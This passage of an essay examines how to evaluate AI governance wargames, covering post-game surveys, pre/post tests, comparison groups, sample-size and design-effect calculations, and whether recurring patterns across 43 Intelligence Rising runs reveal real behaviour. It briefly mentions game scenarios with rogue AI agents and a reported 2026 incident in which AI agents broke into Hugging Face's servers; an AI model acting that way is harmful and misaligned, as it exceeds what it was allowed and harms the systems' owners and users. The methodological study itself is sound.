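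The same player also wished they could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies, but it seemed limited by how little time the facilitator had to make decisions. This feedback is better because the player saw the problem happen. A designer could act on it by adding a second facilitator or limiting what each team can do in a turn.

### Questions that separate the game from the learning

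Some researchers already ask about enjoyment and learning separately. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), participants rate how easy and enjoyable a session was, then say whether each topic now seems less important, more important or equally important. The second question shows which way their views changed, but not whether they improved. In *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025), 30 players answered the same seven open questions about AI image generators before and after a one-hour game, and the researchers marked each answer as accurate, unclear or flawed. These marks can reveal that a player arrived with no opinion and left with a wrong one, which a rating of "I learned a lot" would hide.

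An organiser of an AI governance game could combine these ideas in seven questions, here with the Warsaw game as the example. The first four are about the game:

1. When did you have nothing to do, or not know what you were allowed to do?
2. Which of the facilitator's decisions surprised you, and why?
3. Roughly how many of your team's actions were about animals?
4. Which event seemed least plausible, and what do you know from your own work that makes you think so?

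The other three are about the player:

5. Before and after play: which body can withdraw an American charity's tax-exempt status?
6. Before and after play: how likely is it that a US state will ban cultivated meat in the next twelve months?
7. What do you believe now that you did not believe this morning, and did it come from another player's knowledge, the briefing or something that happened in the story?

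Questions 1 to 4 ask for incidents rather than scores, because a player's general mood is less likely to affect an account of what happened in round two. Question 5 has a correct answer that an organiser can look up, and question 6 will have one within a year. The last part of question 7 helps with the ambiguity in the Warsaw comments. A belief that came from a colleague who has dealt with the tax authorities deserves more trust than one based on an event the players invented.

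### Improving the game makes runs harder to compare

If designers revise a game in response to feedback after every run, each group plays a different version. Any improvement in the comments may come from the new rules or the new players, as with RAND's revisions to Robot Insurgency.

A game's ratings could improve simply because different players took part. Suppose 12 players give a game an average of 5.0 out of 7 for usefulness. The designers shorten the briefing, and the next 12 players give it 5.5. If the standard deviation of the ratings is about one point, as in the Singapore study, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 0.4 points. Gaps of up to 0.8 points would then be common even if the briefing made no difference, so the half-point rise is weak evidence that the shorter briefing helped. Comments about particular faults are more informative.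 If five players in the first run did not understand secret actions and nobody in the second run had that trouble, the new explanation probably worked.

Whether to keep changing a game depends on its purpose. An organiser who is teaching should fix a known fault at once, because giving 19 busy leaders a worse afternoon just to keep the data comparable would waste their time. Researchers who want to compare runs should finish changing the game before those runs begin. The Intelligence Rising facilitators analysed only games run after a second round of redesign, which at least excluded the earliest versions. Organisers who need to keep changing the game can number each version and publish a list of the changes.

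Some improvements remove what a researcher wanted to observe. If Sentient Futures forces players to spend more of their actions on animals, advocates will probably get more practice at the decisions they face in their work. But one of the organisers' main conclusions was that governments under pressure neglected animal welfare, and players of the new version would be less free to neglect it.

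## Tests and comparison groups: measuring what players learned

An organiser who says that a game taught its players something is claiming that the game caused them to know or believe something they otherwise would not. Nobody can observe the same person both playing and not playing, so the organiser has to estimate what would have happened without the game. The simplest way is to ask the players afterwards. An organiser can also test them beforehand, compare them with people who did not play, choose at random who plays, and test everyone again months later. Each step takes more effort and rules out some other explanation for the result.

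### A survey after the game

In January 2024, 27 Finnish officials from ministries and agencies that matter to national security played a game about information warfare. Some played Russia and spread false stories through a mock social media platform and a news site. Most played Finnish government agencies, which had to respond while the organisers added cyberattacks and power cuts. *Wargaming in Information Warfare Training* (Saari, Grahn and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey that 26 of the players completed afterwards. Because working officials from several departments took roles in a crisis, this is about as close as the evidence from other fields comes to an AI governance game.

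The players rated their learning at 4.24 out of 5 on average. We can conclude little from this except that few of them thought the exercise a waste of time. The learning score combines six statements, one of which is "I was motivated to participate", so it partly measures enthusiasm. Many of the players had taken a university course on information warfare beforehand, and we cannot tell from a single survey how much they learned from the course and how much from the game.

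The 11 players who had never taken part in a similar exercise reported learning more than the 15 who had. Saari and colleagues conclude that wargaming especially benefits novices. They may be right, but they also mention a possible novelty effect, in which people respond well to a method partly because it is new to them. The players also judged their performance generously, rating their own success at 8.0 out of 10 and their team's at 8.7, although the two sides were competing for control of the same information space.

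Their written answers are more useful. Of the 18 players who said what they had learned, six mentioned the importance of working with other authorities and five mentioned what other officials or departments could do. An organiser could check the second kind of learning by asking players to match powers to the agencies that hold them.

### How well people judge their own learning

The value of such ratings depends on how well people can tell whether they have learned something. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) tested this in a physics course at Harvard. In the twelfth week, half the class was randomly assigned to a session of active learning, in which students work on the material themselves, while the other half attended a polished lecture with the same content. The two halves swapped for a later class. After each class, the students answered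 12 multiple-choice questions and rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a lot from this lecture" (Harvard Gazette, 2019).

The students scored higher after the active sessions but felt they had learned more from the lectures. Every student attended both kinds of class, so the result cannot come from one half being better at physics. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the researchers repeated the experiment the next semester with the same outcome, and almost 150 undergraduates took part. The lectures probably felt more instructive because a good lecturer makes the ideas feel easy, whereas students who struggle with a problem notice how much they do not understand.

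Because a wargame is an active method, players may underrate what they learn, and the Finnish officials may have learned even more than they thought. But a wargame can also resemble the lecture, because a skilled facilitator with a gripping story can leave players confident that they understand, whether or not they do.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the error. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a pattern like Harvard's: 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. In the randomised trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that these students, who already had a degree and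 a year of medical training, may be better at evaluating their own learning.

If that were right, it would be good news for organisers who invite senior officials, but the researchers offered it as one possible explanation after seeing the result. Another was the subject matter. Medical students also sit exams constantly and learn how accurate their self-ratings were, while nobody has had that kind of feedback on an AGI crisis. Self-ratings can be too high or too low, so an organiser cannot correct them by marking them all up or down.

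### The same questions before and after

A test before the game shows what players already knew. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave a median estimate of the risk from AI of 50% when they arrived and 70% afterwards. An organiser who had asked only afterwards might have credited the event with producing a very worried audience.

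Even the rise from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change. People chose among broad bands such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the survey's analysts counted each answer as the middle of its band, so the median could move only in jumps of 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before the event, 93% already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, which left almost no room to persuade more people. Afterwards 96% agreed, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. An organiser of an AI game who wants to measure changes of belief should ask for exact percentages and expect little movement from an audience that already agrees.

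Before-and-after tests are common in research on games that teach people to recognise misinformation. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* (2026), a review of how researchers design and evaluate such games, includes a study of 45 trainee teachers who knew more about fake news after playing Escape Fake. The study had no comparison group, and some of the gain could have come from taking the first test, because people who have just been asked a question tend to notice the answer when they come across it.

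The lack of a comparison group weakens a study more when the activity is long. Over a semester, students also learn from other courses, the news and each other, so a rise in their scores is weak evidence that any one lesson worked. During a two-hour game, players have little chance to learn from anything else, so a large change in their answers probably does come from the session. The organiser still cannot tell whether a talk by the same expert would have changed the answers just as much.

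### The Naval War College study

The most informative study of what players learn from an educational wargame comes from the US Naval War College, which teaches mid-career and senior officers. The college's game, War at Sea, teaches operational art, the planning of military campaigns so that battles serve a wider strategy. Teams of students refight either the Battle of Leyte Gulf, between the United States and Japan in 1944, or the Falklands War of 1982. Each turn, they decide how to move their units, search for the enemy and fire, and umpires work out and reveal the results.

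Between 2021 and 2023, instructors could choose to add a wargame to this part of the course, and about half of the 17 seminars did. This allowed Amanda Rosen and Lisa Kerr, who work at the college, to compare 35 students who played with 63 who had only readings, lectures and discussion. They tested students' knowledge of Leyte Gulf before this part of the course, after the classes on the battle and, for the players, again after the game. The second test is useful because it separates what the game added from what the classes had already taught.

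In *Wargaming Preferences*, Rosen and Kerr (2024) report that their earlier paper found a statistically significant gain in knowledge. Players knew more after the game than before it, and more than students who did not play. The 2024 paper examines whether students want to learn this way. Before the course, 33% of non-players and 40% of players ranked activities such as wargames among their top three of eight ways to learn. After the course, 77% of players did, while the non-players' figure had barely changed.

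The players also rated a list of statements from 1 to 5. The highest rating, 4.6, was for the game being enjoyable or engaging. They gave 4.4 to understanding the course concepts better than they had straight after the reading, lecture and seminar, and 3.8 to having already seen or discussed ways it would affect their working lives. These ratings and the jump to 77% are reactions, the first of Kirkpatrick's levels. They are useful to a college worried that officers will think games childish, but the knowledge test is better evidence of learning.

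When students ranked playing, preparing and the debrief by how much each had helped them learn, the average rank was 1.6 for playing, 1.9 for preparing and 2.5 for the debrief. The paper labels these figures medians, but they add up to six, as the average ranks of three items must. Rosen and Kerr write that either the students are mistaken or scholars should reconsider how much the debrief matters for experienced graduate students. A reviewer of the paper suggested that students may not notice how the debrief helps them apply what happened in play.

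The Harvard physics students misjudged which class had taught them more, so a ranking like this is weak evidence against debriefs, which improved performance in the meta-analyses. The college could have tested whether debriefs helped by running the game without one in some seminars. For AI governance games, the ranking is mainly a warning that players will not miss the debrief if an organiser cuts it to save time.

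#### The study's weak points

Instructors chose whether to use the game, and those who volunteered may have been better or keener teachers. The middle test partly checks for this, since a better teacher's students should have been ahead by then. It would not detect instructors who lecture no better than their colleagues but are unusually good at teaching through games, and they are probably the most likely to volunteer. The finding may therefore be weaker for instructors who are required to use the game than for those who choose to.

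A bigger problem is that planning, playing and debriefing the game took about six hours on top of the usual case study. Most people would know more about Leyte Gulf after six more hours of any competent teaching, so the study doesn't show whether the game itself or the extra time made the difference. A seminar that spent the same six hours discussing the battle would have been a fairer comparison. The players had also taken two earlier tests on the subject, which may have helped them a little on the last one.

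Only 27 of the 63 non-players answered the second survey, compared with all 35 players. Rosen and Kerr reply that, in the first survey, the dropouts had ranked the ways of learning much as the others had. That is reassuring but does not show that the two groups would have changed in the same way.

If about a third of the 27 non-players who replied still put wargames in their top three, that is nine people. Even if all 36 who did not reply had done the same, the figure for non-players would be 45 out of 63, or 71%, which is below the players' 77%. Missing replies alone therefore cannot explain the difference in preferences, though missing test scores could distort the comparison of knowledge in either direction.

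Rosen and Kerr acknowledge that they could not assign students at random and that their numbers are small. They can no longer repeat the study, because the department liked the game so much that it required every instructor to use one. An organiser who wants a comparison group has to find it before the game becomes compulsory or everyone has played it.

The result is good evidence that a well-made game, given enough time, can teach officers facts and ideas about a historical battle. It also applies to the parts of an AI governance game that have settled answers, such as who has the legal power to shut down a data centre. It is much weaker evidence that players acquire good judgment about AGI, because the college tested officers on a battle whose course historians know.

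#### Other comparisons with students who did not play

University teachers of politics have handled the problem of extra time better. *Disentangling Perception and Performance* reports on 244 students in an introductory international relations course over three years. Some sections took part in simulations while others held debates and discussions, so both groups were active. The simulation sections did better on weekly quizzes and the final exam, among strong and weak students alike. This comparison is more useful to someone deciding how to spend an afternoon, because it sets a game against a realistic alternative.

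Clark and Scherpereel (2023), in *Do Political Science Simulations Promote Knowledge, Engagement, Skills, and Empathy?*, surveyed students before and after a simulation of European Union decision-making, including some who did not take part. (This is a different Scherpereel from the one who studied the vice presidents.) The simulation could increase knowledge and engagement, but its effect on empathy depended on how strong the students' beliefs were beforehand. Players of AI games often hold strong views too, as the players in RAND's Two Moonshots did about China. An organiser should therefore record how firmly each player holds a view before the game, because an average change of zero could hide players moving in opposite directions.

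### Random assignment and a later test

If a coin toss decides whether each person plays, the players and the comparison group will differ only by chance in intelligence, interest and everything else, including traits nobody measured. These differences shrink as the groups grow. Random assignment would have removed the doubt about keen instructors at the Naval War College if the college had also assigned the instructors at random.

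What the comparison group does determines what the study can show. Comparing players with people who did nothing shows whether the game teaches anything, while comparing them with people who spent the same two hours on a briefing paper shows whether the game is worth the trouble of running. Allen and Baughman (2016) made an even closer comparison in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*. They randomly assigned university tutorial groups to one of two workshops, which were identical except that some students took part in a computer-based experiment and analysed their own class's results, while others heard about the experiment and analysed a ready-made set. The students who took part finished with more knowledge and confidence but were no more satisfied, though only 39 students completed the questionnaire.

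RAND could borrow this design. Some groups would play Robot Insurgency, and others would read an account of an earlier run and discuss what its players advised. Both groups would learn about rogue AI agents and the difficulty of attribution, so any difference in what they learned would come from the players having to make the decisions themselves.

Random assignment doesn't help if the researcher then measures the wrong thing. *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games* includes a trial of a game called SchlaWiener with 373 people aged 15 to 25, some of whom read an educational leaflet instead. It lists the finding that the players enjoyed learning more than the leaflet readers did. We can be fairly sure of this given the trial's size and design, but in workplace training enjoyment was almost unrelated to learning.

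The timing of the test can even reverse the result. Wunische (2019), in *Lecture versus Simulation*, compared a lecture with a 30-minute simulation. Students learned more from the lecture at first, but those in the simulation retained the information better, so a test given only on the day would have shown only the lecture's advantage. Wunische also points out that simulations take time from other methods, so a small advantage on the day may not justify one.

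Students can forget less after a simulation than after a lecture and still know less in the end. Suppose that students score 80 after a lecture and 70 after a simulation. If their scores months later are 65 and 68, the simulation was the better choice. If they are 72 and 68, the simulation students have still forgotten much less, but the lecture students know more. An official who may need the lesson in three years should care about the later score itself.

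Officials may object if a random draw keeps them out of a game. Researchers often solve this with a waiting list. An organiser could recruit 24 officials, pick 12 at random to play in March and promise the others a place in July. All 24 would answer the same questions in February, straight after the March game and again in June. The June answers would show how much of what the first group learned had lasted three months. But the comparison ends once the second group plays, so the organiser cannot use it to find out what players remember after a year.

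### What to test, and in whom

Instructors at military colleges have to grade officers who play wargames, so they have met the practical difficulties of testing players. Kuehn (2021), in *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames*, studied one such school by interviewing four experienced faculty members, reading its teaching documents and watching a day of instructor preparation. The study is small and Kuehn presents it as exploratory, but the six obstacles it identifies would be at least as serious for an AI governance game.

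- Gamesmanship: some students hunt for loopholes in the rules to score points, and others "fight the game" by blaming a bad result on its design. The complaint is harder to dismiss in an AI game, where the player who calls the technology tree unrealistic may be right.
- Lack of control: two thinking opponents can take the game anywhere, so a run may never reach the situation that the instructor wanted to assess. RAND's scripted turns avoid this, while one run of Intelligence Rising may end in a treaty and another in war.
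- Multiple faculty roles: the same person runs the game, guides the teams and assesses the students, moving from room to room. About a third of the school's instructors were new to teaching and still learning the rules themselves.
- Receptiveness to feedback: students have to switch quickly from absorbing play to hearing criticism, and the game may have produced more material than anyone can take in.
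- Evaluating individuals within teams: a good decision may be the work of one member, and a quiet player may have thought more clearly than the leader.
- Fairness: in a first game, students' performance may show how fast they learn rules more than how well they understand the subject.

The school's instructors dealt with unpredictable play by assessing qualities that show up whatever a team decides. One of their scoring guides covered how students framed the problem, managed risk and communicated. An AI governance game could do the same, for instance by having an observer note whether each player considered a rogue AI as well as China. Kuehn also suggests adapting the sheets on which teams record their decisions each turn to capture reasoning or risk. Having each player fill in a sheet alone would also solve much of the problem of judging individuals.

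Observers who know that a player has just finished a game may expect to see improvement. An organiser could reduce this bias by giving players a short written case before and after the game, removing the dates from their answers and asking two people to mark them independently. If the markers often disagree, the scoring guide is too vague to measure learning reliably. Some of the school's instructors were not satisfied with how well their scoring guides captured what students did.

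A test case should differ from the game. Someone who has played Robot Insurgency could read about a hospital system that has started sending out false test results, then write down whom they would contact first, what they would need to know and what they would do in the meantime. If the cause is a careless contractor, a player who learned to look for measures that make sense under several explanations should do better than one who remembers only that the machines were responsible in the game.

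Such a test is easier to write before the game. *Educational Wargaming* (Combe, 2021) draws this lesson from a student-designed Cold War card game at Marine Corps University. Designers should settle the learning objectives first, then the rules, then the assessment tools, with each nearly complete before they start the next. An organiser who thinks about testing only after finishing an AI game will be tempted to ask what happened in the story, since those questions are the quickest to write.

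### How many players a test needs

People's scores vary for many reasons besides the game, so a small study can easily miss a real effect or find one that is not there. The number of players an organiser needs depends mostly on how large an effect they hope to detect. A difference of d = 0.5, half a standard deviation, is a reasonable starting point because it is close to the cautious estimate for debriefs. The standard formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups is

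n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 reflects the convention of allowing at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With d = 0.5, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 players and 63 people in the comparison group.

That figure assumes each person's score is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely in a wargame. If one persuasive player convinces the table that China would never cooperate, several others may give the same answer on the test. A run of 12 players therefore provides less information than 12 separate people would. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if players in the same run are no more alike than players from different runs, and 1 if everyone in a run gives the same answer. They multiply the correlation by the number of other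 players in the run and add 1 to get the design effect, then multiply the planned sample size by it.

With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. This raises the number of players from 63 to about 132, or 11 runs of 12. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI governance games, so it is worth repeating the calculation with other values.

| Size of the effect (d) | Runs of 12 if players do not influence one another | If the correlation is 0.05 | If it is 0.1 | If it is 0.3 |
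|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (large) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 6 | 9 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.25 (small) | 21 | 33 | 44 | 90 |

These runs cover only the players, and the study also needs a comparison group. If its members meet in groups of 12 to discuss a briefing, they influence one another too, so the study needs another 11 sessions, bringing the total to about 264 people. If they read the briefing alone, a comparison group of about 63 is enough. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when there are few, so a careful organiser would add one or two.

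A single two-hour game may have an effect smaller than half a standard deviation, because most participants in the debrief studies practised more than once. If the effect is a quarter of a standard deviation, the study needs four times as many runs.

RAND's four runs of Robot Insurgency would have been too few to reliably detect even a large effect at a correlation of 0.1. Its exercise on the AI-designed virus had ten groups, close to the 11 runs needed to detect a medium effect. An organisation that has held hundreds of runs could hold enough of one scenario to detect a medium effect, if it also recruited a comparison group and stopped revising the scenario during the study.

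Testing players before the game reduces the number of runs a study needs. Much of the variation in final scores comes from what people knew at the start, and the analyst can subtract that part. If scores before and after the game correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of its original size, and the 11 runs become about six. The extra test takes each player perhaps ten minutes.

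### What exists for AI governance games

No one seems to have tested an AI governance game this way. The best evidence on players' beliefs is still the Intelligence Rising facilitators' impression that big changes are possible, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew from almost 200 hours of play.

Such impressions have some value, because someone who has led dozens of games can recognise a player who scoffed at the first briefing but was asking worried questions by the last turn. But facilitators cannot tell what quiet players are thinking, do not meet the group again a month later, and may mistake politeness for agreement. They also designed the game, so they probably want it to work. "Possible" is the right word for what they saw, since a few striking changes of mind in 43 games would justify it even if most players kept their original views.

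Mani and colleagues conducted the survey and interview study that the team announced in the 2024 preprint of the paper. In the February 2025 journal version, the team still described the work as forthcoming but said the evaluations had taken place. As of early December 2026, the team does not appear to have published the results, and no one else appears to have published a comparable study of an AI governance game. Academic papers often take years to publish, so the delay does not suggest that the findings were disappointing.

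Even without a comparison group, the study could improve greatly on impressions. It could measure how many players changed their minds, by how much and in which direction. Interviews might also show what prompted the change, such as a technology they had not heard of or the experience of losing control in the last round. It would be harder to say whether their views had improved, as with the audience at the Harvard event.

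The team held enough games between 2020 and 2024 to detect a medium effect. With eight players to a run and a correlation of 0.1, that would take about 14 runs, and the team held three times as many. Many of the players were students, who are easier than officials to find again for a later test. A student society with 16 members could draw lots, let eight play in October and the other eight in January, and give everyone the same questions in September and December. The answers could confirm or correct the facilitators' impression of what students learn, and students make up a large share of the players, but they would not show what a minister learns from the game.

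## Behaviour that recurs across runs, and what it is evidence of

An organiser can also learn from a game by watching what the players do, without testing anyone. When one group after another makes the same move, real governments and companies might make it too, but the pattern can also have causes that have nothing to do with the real world.

### Where a pattern comes from

Emergent behaviour is any conduct or outcome that the rules and scenario didn't prescribe or make nearly certain. Every group that plays Robot Insurgency faces uncontrolled AI agents in turn 2 because RAND wrote the turn that way. Intelligence Rising is less scripted, but its designers set it up so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments acted early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments fell behind in most runs, which mainly shows that the design worked.

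Rules can also produce a pattern by rewarding it. Soft power, hard power and cyber power all count towards winning in Intelligence Rising, so a state that builds them up is playing well. The designer of The Endgame considered giving each faction its own public win condition, with everyone else losing if the AI met its condition, according to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. If the American condition were to lead the world in AI, an American race for the lead couldn't count as a finding, because the rules would reward it.

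Other patterns come from assumptions the players bring with them. In Intelligence Rising, players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company tended to sit at one table and plan together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. This fits the definition of emergent behaviour, but the players were mostly Europeans and Americans, and no in-person run took place in China, so the pattern is better evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese system than of how it works.

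The facilitator's rulings are a fourth source of recurring patterns. When the American team tried to nationalise an AI company, facilitators made it pass extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then list as a recurring pattern that complete nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West. This is a reasonable view of the two countries, but the facilitators held it before the runs began.

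### The 43 runs of Intelligence Rising

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues is the fullest account of recurring behaviour in an AI governance game. It covers 43 runs between September 2020 and July 2024. The three facilitators were Shahar Avin, who led or co-led 20 runs, James Fox (19) and Ross Gruetzemacher (15). Ten runs had more than one facilitator.

After each run, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recounting the early, middle, late and final stages and rating the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage or competition for researchers. The facilitators did this for 17 runs, and also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the runs. Before the study, Alexander Saeri, a colleague who had not led any of the runs, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then listed recurring storylines, strategies and behaviours. Saeri put the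 list items on virtual sticky notes, and the three facilitators worked together to sort them into twelve clusters and name the clusters.

| Pattern | What tended to happen | Part of the game that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberwarfare | Teams stole or sabotaged research in secret while acting respectably in public | Secret actions, cyber power scores |
| Several winners | More than one team built the most advanced AI on the final turn | Victory conditions |
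| Races between companies | Companies almost always raced when all research was public | Scores for research capacity |
| Races that destabilise | In quite a few runs, the bloc in second place attacked the leader | Victory conditions, power scores |
| Blocs along national lines | Companies sided with their own governments | Choice of teams |
| Taiwan | It often came up but rarely decided the outcome | Hard power, computing resources |
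| Difficult cooperation | In the few runs with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, teams often broke it | An optional secret question about defecting |
| Slow government policy | Global stability fell, for example from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by turn 4 | Problems attached to new technologies |
| Disruptive US elections | New presidents dropped earlier strategies | An election every two turns, settled by dice |
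| Autonomous weapons | The US government and its companies argued over building them | An option in the technology tree |
| Gathering resources | Teams competed for AI researchers and computing power | Scores for research capacity |
| Supply disruptions | They slowed AI without stopping it, and bred mistrust | Facilitators' rulings on blockades and similar actions |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the part of the game behind most of these patterns, which shows that few arose independently of the design. They mostly describe frequency in phrases such as "in quite a few games", though the theme ratings could have supplied figures for the 17 runs with forms. For the other 26, the patterns depend on client reports and on memories up to four years old, and a facilitator is more likely to remember a run that ended in nuclear war than one that ended uneventfully.

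The designers expect the most advanced AI in the game to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team was ready to deploy it, the facilitator nearly always offered the choice of delaying because of imminent safety concerns. No team delayed, although many of the players knew about AI safety, and those playing companies had often spent much of the game urging everyone else to take it seriously.

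Bad memory is less likely to distort this result than the others. A facilitator might misremember whether spying happened in half the runs or two-thirds, but would probably remember the one team that stopped at the last moment.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that runs frequently ended better when players paused AI development before anyone reached that stage, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". A group that pauses early may never face the final choice, so the teams that did face it were the ones that had kept going. The zero therefore describes what reckless or hurried groups do at the last moment, and doesn't show that players were never cautious.

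The rules also partly explain the better endings. The designers put safety technologies in the technology tree, and a safety check, usually involving a dice roll, helps decide the ending. A pause gives teams time to finish the safety work. Whether a pause of similar length would make real AI safe depends on how hard the real safety problem is, which players could not learn from the game.

### Does a recurring pattern reveal something about the real problem?

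The argument that real AI companies would also refuse to delay has four premises:

1. Many separate groups made the same choice.
2. The game left them a real chance to choose differently.
3. The players decided roughly as real company leaders would.
4. Real leaders will face similar pressures.

The argument is weaker than the number 43 makes it look, though it still has some force.

#### How separate the groups were

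If each run independently had the same probability p of producing a delay, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 runs would be (1 − p)⁴³. This falls to 5% when p is 6.7%, so the true rate is below about 7% with 95% confidence. The common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the same answer here. Facilitators offered the choice in almost all runs. If they offered it in only 35, the upper limit rises to about 8%.

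The runs were not independent, because the same three people led them all. One facilitator may describe the safety concern vaguely and another may make it alarming, or all three may let players sense that the session builds up to deployment. The design effect applies to runs that share a facilitator, as well as to players who share a run. With about 14 runs per facilitator and a correlation of 0.2 between runs led by the same person, the design effect is about 3.7, so the 43 runs provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

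| Correlation between runs with the same facilitator | Equivalent number of independent runs | Highest rate of delay that fits the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 41% |

These figures are approximate because they assume that the facilitators led equal numbers of runs and ignore the runs they shared. The right correlation is unknown, and it can't be estimated from the deployment result because every run came out the same way. But even if the true rate of delay were 23%, about three teams in four would still deploy. The runs are therefore fairly good evidence that teams in this game usually deploy, but poor evidence that they never delay.

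#### Whether players could have chosen differently

The explicit offer strengthens the finding, since players cannot have overlooked the option. But teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Unlike a real company, which would still be in business the next day, a team that postponed a release in the last ten minutes would go home without finding out what its AI did. Players may simply have wanted to see what happened.

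Rivals also gave teams a reason to deploy. When several teams were about to deploy, each rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to spoil the ending. A team that held back alone gave up its chance of winning and removed only part of the danger. A real company might keep going for a similar reason, so the players' choice may be evidence about races, even if it is weak evidence of how much companies care about safety.

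The facilitators helped design the game, made the rulings, chose which events to remember, grouped the patterns and wrote the paper. Someone who believes that AI races are dangerous could unintentionally push the result in that direction at any of these stages. The game's stated purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic AI risk, and a run in which nobody stops serves that purpose well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warn that the facilitators regularly exchanged experiences, so their three lists were not independent. Saeri's involvement helps only a little, because Saeri had no separate record of what happened.

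#### Whether players resemble company leaders

Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, mostly in circles already interested in AI risk. In at least 25 runs, more than half the players worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. All five conference runs took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and often worry about AI.

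Players who worry about AI could bias the result in either direction. They might be more willing to delay than an ordinary executive, so their failure to delay would strengthen the finding. But they also tend to believe that companies will behave recklessly, and a player acting as Microsoft may portray the company they fear. In that case the runs show what the AI safety community expects of companies. To distinguish these explanations, facilitators could ask each player privately, straight after the decision, what they themselves would have done in the job and what they think the real chief executive would do.

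Staff of AI companies, the players closest to the real decision, booked four runs. No team delayed in those runs either, but four runs are too few to rule out a true rate of delay as high as 53%. Most of these players would probably not make the decision at their own company.

#### Whether the real pressures are similar

Real companies have boards, lawyers, regulators and employees who might refuse to go along, any of whom could slow a release. Companies also have far more money at stake than a team of two or three players with an abstract budget. An organiser cannot find out whether these checks or the money matter more by running the game again.

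Simpler experiments can at least show whether competition pushes people towards risk when nobody is playing a role. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people competing in pairs. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody could plan for the last one.

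The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. The researchers looked for these effects only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the effects need to be confirmed in a new experiment. If confirmed, they would support the idea behind several of the Intelligence Rising patterns that people in a race respond more to their rivals than to the size of the danger. They would not settle the question of deployment, because the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, while an unsafe AI could harm everyone, including people who had been careful.

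### Changing one thing at a time

Repeating the same game with the same people running it can make a pattern look reliable without showing what causes it. An organiser learns more by changing only one feature and checking whether the pattern still appears.

#### A different facilitator

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much a game's results depend on the person or system that decides what happens after each action. The test used nine games about a real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players' 378 actions followed a script. For each action, the rulebook turned the player's stated odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls but had AI judges set the targets.

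Judges that were free to set their own targets reached a different outcome from the rulebook on about 12% of the actions. When Epstein asked the same judges to rule again, they changed 14% to 16% of their own outcomes. The second figure counts a judge's inconsistency twice, because both rulings can vary, while the rulebook always gives the same answer. Judges that had to start from the rulebook's target and adjust it changed 3% to 6% of their outcomes on a second attempt. This is a good reason for facilitators to start from a written rule too.

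Epstein then checked how much the exercise's published findings changed with the adjudicator. One finding, based on 190 rulings, appeared in all nine games on every adjudicator's first attempt and dropped to eight in only one repeat. Another was based on 15 rulings, and four of the six alternative adjudicators changed how often it appeared. Epstein's judges were AIs, the players could not react to them, and nobody knows which rulings were right, so the percentages may not apply to human facilitators, but the advice to count the rulings behind a conclusion does. The claim that nationalisation fails in the United States depends on a facilitator's ruling each time a team tried it, whereas the refusal to delay was the players' own decision in almost every run. A facilitator with different ideas about Congress would therefore have had little effect on that refusal, though one who described the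 danger more vividly might have changed it.

#### Different players

The 43 runs already included AI companies, insurance companies, think tanks, university courses and student societies, and these groups could be compared if the facilitators had complete records. Players acting as China usually took AI safety at least as seriously as the American team did. A government planning policy around that would want to know whether it came from knowledge or politeness. For this and other patterns that concern China, the obvious change is to invite Chinese players or people who have worked with Chinese officials.

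AI players would make it easier to increase the number of runs, but they would be a poor substitute for people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested advanced language models in simplified AI races and found that they followed more extreme strategies than people did. Models that could recite the rules did not always keep track of the state of the game, and presenting the same information differently could change their later play. A thousand runs with the same model may reflect little more than that model's habits, and would produce a misleadingly narrow margin of error.

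#### A different rule

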